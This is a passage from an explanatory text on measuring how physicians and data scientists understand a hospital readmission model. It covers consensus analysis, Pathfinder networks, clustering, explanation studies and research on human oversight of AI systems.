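Researchers can observe M, the share of questions that two people answer the same way. In one test, two students gave the same answer to 34 of 40 true-or-false questions, so M was 0.85 and the product of their competences should be 0.70. Each student scored 0.80 after correction for guessing, so the actual product was 0.64.

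Factor analysis, a technique for explaining many correlations with a few underlying variables, finds the competences that best fit all the pairs. If the group shares one set of answers, the first factor should account for several times as much of the variation as the second, and everyone should have a positive value on it. The method then infers the shared answers, giving more weight to people with higher competence. For example, if someone with a competence of 0.8 answers "true" and someone with 0.2 answers "false", the probability that the shared answer is "true" is 0.86.

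Romney and colleagues gave the 40 general-knowledge questions to 41 students. The competences they estimated without using the correct answers correlated at 0.93 with those based on the students' real scores. They also reanalysed interviews from a Guatemalan town, where about two dozen people had classified 27 diseases. The first factor accounted for 69% of the variation in answers about whether a disease is contagious, and the second for 8%, so people evidently shared one set of answers. For answers about whether a disease needs hot or cold medicine, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first. The researchers then analysed only the 12 people with positive values to see whether this smaller group shared a view, but again found no single dominant factor.

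Physicians and data scientists could mark statements about the readmission model as true or false, and the hospital could analyse each group's answers separately and then together. If each group's answers had one dominant factor but the combined answers did not, this would suggest that each profession has its own shared account of the model. A group of three is too small for this check because its three pairs give only three equations for three unknown competences. A group of four gives six equations for four unknowns, which leaves two to test the fit.

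The word "competence" is misleading because the method measures agreement with the group. The shared answer may be right by definition when a question is about a culture's own beliefs, but what a model relies on does not depend on what anyone thinks. In the general-knowledge test, most students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was Burton, and the method identified their answer as correct. A shared mistake about the ward code could be counted as correct in the same way. In the earlier rankings, data scientist 2 matched the reference exactly but had the lowest average similarity to the other data scientists, 0.45.

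Projection makes this problem worse. The method assumes that people who don't know an answer guess, so their errors are scattered. If physicians with similar views about patients all projected those views onto the model, they would make the same errors, and these would look like shared knowledge.

### Comparing networks of concepts

Rankings and true-or-false answers measure each belief separately. *Network Structures in Proximity Data* (Schvaneveldt, Durso and Dearholt, 1989) describes Pathfinder, a method that instead maps how a person connects a set of concepts. Davis, Curtis and Tschetter examined Pathfinder as a way to evaluate training, because experts and novices organise what they know differently.

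Participants rate how closely related each pair of concepts is. The five inputs and the score make six concepts and 15 pairs. Researchers convert the ratings to distances, with small numbers for closely related concepts, and start with a network that links every pair. Pathfinder then removes a link if an indirect path between the same two concepts is shorter. The length of a path with links w₁, w₂ and so on is

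length = (w₁^r + w₂^r + …)^(1/r)

The researchers choose r, which determines how the length of a path is calculated. If r is 1, the length is the sum of the distances along its links, which assumes that a distance of 4 is twice a distance of 2. If r is infinite, the length is the longest link in the path, so only the order of the ratings matters. A second setting, q, limits how many links an indirect path can have.

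The choice of r and q can change whether a person seems to connect two concepts directly. Suppose a physician's ratings put creatinine and age at a distance of 2, age and the score at 3, and creatinine and the score at 4. With r at 1, the path through age has a length of 5, so the direct link from creatinine to the score stays. With r at infinity, that path has a length of 3, and the direct link disappears. Researchers should fix r and q before seeing the data and use the same values for both groups.

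A simple way to compare two networks is to divide the number of links they share by the number that appear in either. If a physician's network has five links, a data scientist's has six, and three appear in both, the similarity is 3/8, or about 0.38. If the links were placed at random among 15 pairs, the networks would share two on average, so sharing three is only slightly more than chance. The hospital could calculate this similarity for every pair of people and run the permutation test on the results.

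Pathfinder is a weaker choice for measuring error. A physician asked "How related are creatinine and white-cell count?" may think the question is about patients rather than the model, and rate the two as close because both are often abnormal in sick people. Pathfinder's links also don't show whether one thing raises or lowers another. The correct rating for two inputs is unclear too, since the model may use both without connecting them.

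### Letting the data define the groups

The methods so far start with two professions and test whether their beliefs differ. Researchers can instead group people by their beliefs first, then see who is in each group. Kunkel, Ngo and colleagues (2021) did this in *Identifying Group-Specific Mental Models of Recommender Systems* with 170 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about how such systems work.

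Each participant chose a familiar system, such as Netflix's recommendations, and described how it works by placing cards in up to seven steps. There were 35 cards. Sixteen described things that recommender systems typically do, such as "Calculating a similarity score between users", and 12 described misconceptions or side issues, such as "Employees suggest items for me". The rest were question marks or blank cards for people's own ideas. The researchers measured the difference between two people as

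difference = 0.7 × difference in the steps chosen for cards both people used + 0.3 × difference in the number of cards used

They then repeatedly merged the most similar people into clusters, and found that three clusters fitted best.

| Group | People | Average number of cards used | How the researchers describe its mental model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 8.5 | Organised by concept, such as users or items |
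| 2 | 79 | 16.8 | A procedure that runs from collecting data to presenting recommendations |
| 3 | 25 | 31.6 | Extensive, with a more human-like view of the system |

People with the procedural model rated their system more transparent than the first group did (4.09 versus 3.76 out of 5). People in the third group were the least confident that they could understand the recommendation process if someone explained it.

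The clusters were not very distinct. Their silhouette index, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when clusters are compact and far apart, was 0.237. The groups also differed so much in how many cards they used that the clustering may have partly sorted people by how they approached the task. The third group used nearly all the cards, including many that described misconceptions. Kunkel's 2023 dissertation, *Mental Models, Explanations, Visualizations*, which includes the study, calls this group's mental model "quite confused", but some members may have assumed that they were supposed to use every card. According to the original paper, some participants may not have read all the cards.

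The study did not compare professions or check anyone's account against the system they had chosen. The hospital could still use the study's method to cluster its physicians and data scientists together, without using their job titles, and then count how many of each are in every cluster. If most clusters contained both, training designed for each profession would miss the real divisions. However, the hospital should not run a permutation test on the differences between the clusters, because clustering forms groups that differ, which almost guarantees a small p-value.

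### What to report

For the six people in the example, the hospital's report should include the following.

| What to report | Result |
|---|---|
| Physicians' average correlation with the reference | −0.67 (individuals from −0.8 to −0.6) |
| Data scientists' average correlation with the reference | 0.63 (individuals from 0.2 to 1.0) |
| Average similarity between the groups | −0.12 |
| Average similarity within each group | Physicians 0.77, data scientists 0.57 |
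| Permutation test of the separation | p = 0.10, the lowest possible with three and three |
| Correlations with the reference if creatinine and white-cell count swap places | Physicians −0.80, data scientists 0.50 |
| Similarity between the groups without data scientist 2 | 0.15 |
| Average rank of the ward code (reference rank 2) | Physicians 4.7, data scientists 3.7 |

The first two rows differ slightly from the earlier −0.6 and 0.7 because they are averages of each person's correlation, while the earlier values were calculated from the group's average order.

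The report should list every input, as the last row does for the ward code, because readers cannot tell from the overall figures which beliefs are wrong. If the hospital instead used a questionnaire with 40 statements and tested each one for a difference between the groups, about two could fall below p = 0.05 by chance alone. The report should say how many statements were tested, and the hospital should either correct for that number or treat the differences as tentative until it has checked them with new participants. Scores from diagrams and prediction tests need their own rows.

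## Deciding who should change, and whether it helps

The simplest way to close the gap would be for the data scientists to teach the physicians. If this worked perfectly, the physicians would adopt the data scientists' order: prior admissions, age, creatinine, ward code and white-cell count. The correlation between the groups would rise from 0.1 to 1, closing the gap, and the physicians' correlation with the reference would improve from −0.6 to 0.7. But both groups would then rank the ward code fourth, although the model relies on it second most.

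If both groups corrected this one error by moving the ward code up to second place, age and creatinine would each drop a place and the ranking would match the reference exactly.

The gap would also disappear if the data scientists adopted the physicians' order, but the data scientists' correlation with the reference would fall from 0.7 to −0.6. A hospital that measured only the gap would count the two outcomes as equally successful.

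### A decision for each belief

A group can be right about one input and wrong about another, so the hospital should go through the beliefs one at a time. It should include those on which the groups nearly agree, such as the low rank of the ward code. For each belief, the reviewers can follow four steps:

1. State the belief as a claim that a test on the model could refute.
2. Find the result in the reference account, or run the test. If no test is possible yet, record the claim as unsettled and don't correct anyone.
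3. Compare each group's answer with the result, allowing for uncertainty in the result.
4. Ask separately whether what the model does makes sense for patients.

| Who is wrong | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the physicians, about the model | They rank prior admissions fourth, but the model relies on it most | Show them the test result, then use new cases to check that they predict the model better |
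| Only the data scientists, about the model | They think higher creatinine raises everyone's score, but physicians have noticed that it barely matters for patients with many prior admissions | Correct the data scientists and the model's documentation, and review any decisions based on the mistake |
| Both groups, about the model | Both rank the ward code too low | Teach both from the test result, and find out whether they got the belief from the same source |
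| Neither group, but the model conflicts with medical knowledge | Both know that the ward code matters, and physicians object that the wards have changed | Compare the model's scores with what happened to patients, then change the model, restrict its use or revise the medical belief |

If both groups are right about the model, any remaining dispute is about patients or about how the hospital should use the model.

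A belief can be wrong about the model and still point to a conflict between the model and medical knowledge, so the fourth step applies to every belief. A physician who thinks the model detects infections is wrong, but she may be right that it should distinguish an infection from the effect of steroids. The hospital should then correct her belief and consider adding drugs to the model's inputs.

Some differences are too uncertain to act on. For example, the hospital should not correct anyone about the order of creatinine and white-cell count until it has tested more patients. It should also correct individuals rather than whole groups, since data scientist 2 needs no correction.

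### How practitioners decide who is wrong

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies about how they make models understandable. Most were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, in fields such as banking and healthcare. The paper calls domain experts "model breakers" because they help find a model's faults.

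When a person's expectation did not match the model, the machine-learning experts tended to assume they knew the correct answer. They used this assumption to judge whether the person or the model was wrong, and whether to revise the model.

A consultant used "superstition" for a client's belief that something is always true and important, and expected most such beliefs to be true and some to be folk wisdom. A physician who builds models wanted to work out when the model was right and then persuade people to follow it. A chief technology officer thought that people's forecasts are usually only slightly wrong, while a model that lacks context can be wrong by orders of magnitude. With such different starting points, these three might well blame different sides for the same mismatch.

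A data scientist who judges by intuition uses their own mental model as the reference account. When a physician notices that patients from one ward get surprisingly high scores, a data scientist who believes that the ward code hardly matters could dismiss this as a coincidence, even if the physician is right. Hong and colleagues' interviews show that this risk exists, but the researchers did not measure how often such judgements were correct. They also acknowledge that they did not interview people in every role they identified.

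One interviewee, the head of machine learning at an internet company, used a method that relies less on intuition. Her team turned people's expectations into "shape constraints", which are rules about how an input may affect the output. For example, a constraint could guarantee that a better exam score would never lower a prediction. If adding a constraint makes the model much less accurate, the expectation behind it may be wrong. She said good tools for finding out why were lacking.

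The readmission team could use this method when physicians say that higher creatinine should never lower a score. The data scientists would refit the model with that constraint and test both versions on new patients. If the AUC stayed at 0.78, the hospital could adopt the constrained version with little loss of predictive performance. If it fell to 0.75, something in the records would conflict with the physicians' expectation.

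One possible reason is that many patients with very high creatinine die within 30 days and so never return. The original model would then be right to predict few returns, but using its low scores to decide who needs care would be dangerous. The remedy would be to change what the model predicts, perhaps to "return or death within 30 days".

Software can help experts find such conflicts. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows a model's decision rules beside the results of three attribution methods. Users look for contradictions, compare them with domain knowledge, and refine the data, the rules or the choice of explanation method. The three specialists who tried it found it useful for identifying influential inputs and avoiding too much trust in predictions. The one without a background in explainable AI had more trouble linking the rules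 to the attributions.

Someone still has to test the model to settle the contradictions that users find, since domain knowledge shows only which explanation is more plausible.

### Correcting a misread explanation

Some physicians may be wrong about the model because they misread an explanation of it. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied such misreadings in *Explanation Navigator* and tested a chatbot meant to correct them. They first interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw an attribution chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves for one applicant. An ICE curve shows how the score would change if one input varied and the others stayed the same.

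Participants mostly understood what each explanation showed, but they drew conclusions it could not support. All nine judged an input's importance to the current score from the size or shape of its ICE curve. In the readmission model, a creatinine curve might rise steeply above 3 mg/dL, but creatinine could contribute almost nothing to the score of a patient whose reading is 1. Four participants mistakenly thought the size and sign of an input's contribution in the attribution chart showed what would happen if the input changed.

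Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably help. One participant ranked the inputs by their ICE curves, saw that the attribution chart seemed to match, and took this as proof that the curves measure importance. A first version of the chatbot, which answered each question with a suitable explanation, also failed to correct many misreadings.

The researchers then changed the chatbot so that it first checks whether the on-screen explanation can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and shows another explanation that can. They tested this version online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either attribution charts or ICE curves. About a third had no chatbot, a third had one that only explained the limits of what they saw, and a third had the full version.

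People given a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the share of those six that people got right.

| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot explains limits | Chatbot explains limits and shows another explanation |
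|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Some of this gain could come from people learning to answer "cannot tell" more often, since giving that answer to all ten questions would have scored 60%. But people who had used the full chatbot also did about 13 percentage points better on the four questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply become more cautious. They also spent about six minutes longer on the study than people without a chatbot, so extra practice of another kind might have helped too.

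The paper reports that accuracy across all ten questions rose from 40.1% to 72.0% for ICE curves and from 49.3% to 76.0% for attribution charts. The attribution chart figures don't quite match the paper's separate results for the two kinds of question, which imply about 44% and 72%, but the improvement is similar either way.

The study measured how accurately participants understood the explanations, which is only a step towards understanding the model accurately. Some questions about ICE curves asked how the model's score would change, but participants could read the answer from the curve.

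The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they rated the explanations to understand. Xuan and colleagues also note that they have not tested the chatbot with expert users. Physicians may be harder to correct, because they can fill gaps in an explanation with medical knowledge that is true of patients but may not be true of the AI system.

### Explanations in the user's own terms

Another remedy is to fit explanations to what users already believe. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, MIND-X, and try it on detecting fake product reviews. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise a fake. Participants tended to trust reviews that were short and plain or that mentioned both good and bad points, and they distrusted long, elaborate ones.

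The researchers wrote these cues into instructions for ChatGPT 5.0, which classified each review and explained its answer in terms of the cues. They also instructed it to turn the result into a convincing explanation for shoppers. For six reviews, 166 people then compared these explanations with a display that highlighted words in the review. They answered on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to 2 (written explanation much better).

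| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Decision support | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Lower mental effort | 0.83 |

All six averages were significantly above zero, so people preferred the written explanations. The separate ratings add little further evidence, because most of them were strongly correlated. For example, the correlation between satisfaction and understandability was about 0.99.

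None of the ratings measured accuracy about the model, and Naveed and colleagues did not assess whether the explanations were faithful to it. The instructions were not meant to reproduce the classifier's decision logic. The highlighted words came from a different classifier, so participants were comparing explanations of two models. ChatGPT had also classified every review in the test correctly, so the study can't show whether an equally convincing explanation would have misled people when the classification was wrong.

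In a hospital, this approach could hide the mistakes that the four steps are meant to find. Suppose the hospital asked physicians why patients return and told a language model to explain the readmission scores in those terms. The explanations would probably mention kidney function and infections, but rarely ward codes. Physicians might like the explanations and still be wrong about the ward code, perhaps with more confidence than before.

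The method separates what to explain from how to explain it. The hospital could use this separation more safely by taking the content of each explanation from the reference account and using the physicians' interviews only to choose the wording and level of detail.

### How much a reviewer needs to understand

Naveed and colleagues argue that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to make sense of a system, and that an explanation's value has to be shown in use. They would therefore not count the lack of a faithfulness test against their explanations. Two practitioners whom Hong and colleagues interviewed made the related point that people often can't explain their own decisions well, and that it is therefore unrealistic to expect a perfect account from a model.

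On this view, a physician needs a well-validated model and results that make clinical sense. She already relies on creatinine readings without knowing how the analyser works, because the laboratory checks it against samples with known values. The Zurich clinicians also cared more about whether a result was clinically plausible than about what the model was doing.

The opposing argument comes largely from safety engineering. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people with more accurate mental models are better at monitoring a system, anticipating its failures and stepping in. For example, drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding its unsafe behaviour than drivers who only know how to operate it.

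Validation may show how often a model is right on average, but a physician also has to decide whether to trust it for the patient in front of her, so she needs to know its error boundary, the line between the cases it handles well and those it tends to get wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 patients take steroids. The readmission model is correct for ten of them and for 76 of the other 80. The physician's judgement is correct 80% of the time in both groups.

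| What the physician does | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always uses her own judgement | 80 |
| Always follows the model | 86 |
| Overrides the model for the 20 patients on steroids | 92 |
| Overrides it for 20 kidney patients not on steroids, about whom it is right 19 times | 83 |

If she knows the real boundary, she makes six more correct decisions than she would by always following the model, but if she has a false belief about the boundary, she makes three fewer. She doesn't need to understand the algorithm to know that the model does badly on patients who take steroids. But if she knows that the model has no information about drugs, she can expect this failure before seeing any examples and watch for other drugs that affect blood results.

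The boundary can move when developers update a model. Suppose a new version includes drug records and is right about 18 of the 20 patients on steroids, but only 72 of the others. Its total number of correct answers rises from 86 to 90. But if the physician keeps overriding it for patients on steroids, she now makes 88 correct decisions instead of 92, even though the model is more accurate overall.

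Gagan Bansal and others studied this problem as a trade-off between performance and compatibility in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Hong and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that people and AI systems can perform better together when people's mental models match how the AI behaves. The hospital should therefore repeat its tests after an update and tell physicians which kinds of error have changed.

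But knowing how a system works does not always lead to better oversight. Rismani and colleagues recruited 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants and randomly assigned each to watch either a four-minute video on how to use an assistant or a nine-minute version that also explained how it generates suggestions. Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter. Whenever they asked for help, the assistant offered up to five suggestions. The researchers had set it to put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

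People who had seen the longer video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more language errors per word, by about 0.67 standard deviations. The researchers had expected fewer errors. This group also accepted more flawed suggestions per word, although this result comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple tests. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in how evaluators rated the relevance, flow and tone of their letters.

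Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant may have trusted it too much. That is possible, but the evidence is limited. A pilot study with eight people had suggested the opposite, since 11% of the suggestions accepted after the longer video contained mistakes, compared with 22% after the shorter one. In the main study, 16 of the 24 people who saw the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with ten of the 24 who saw the longer one. The researchers checked whether this difference affected which suggestions people accepted and found no significant effect, but they don't describe the same check for errors in the finished letters.

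The longer video also taught people little that would help them catch these mistakes. It explained how the assistant produces and filters suggestions, but the mistakes were in suggestions that the software had picked at random. Nobody could have predicted from the explanation which suggestions would be flawed, so people could catch the mistakes only by reading carefully. The experiment is therefore evidence against assuming that explaining a mechanism always improves oversight, but it is much weaker evidence about the value of knowing where a system fails.

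How much a physician needs to understand about the readmission model probably depends on her role. The model's tested accuracy and a list of known exceptions may be enough if she only uses individual scores. If she has to approve the model for the hospital, she also needs to know what information it uses and lacks so that she can anticipate failures nobody has recorded yet. She doesn't need to know how the algorithm fits its parameters to do this.

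Before designing a training course, the hospital could test this by randomly assigning physicians to either a lesson on where the model fails or an equally long lesson on how its algorithm works. Both groups would then predict the model's outputs and make their own decisions about new patients, including some who take steroids. The hospital could compare how accurately each group predicted the outputs and how many of its decisions were right, and ask about satisfaction separately.
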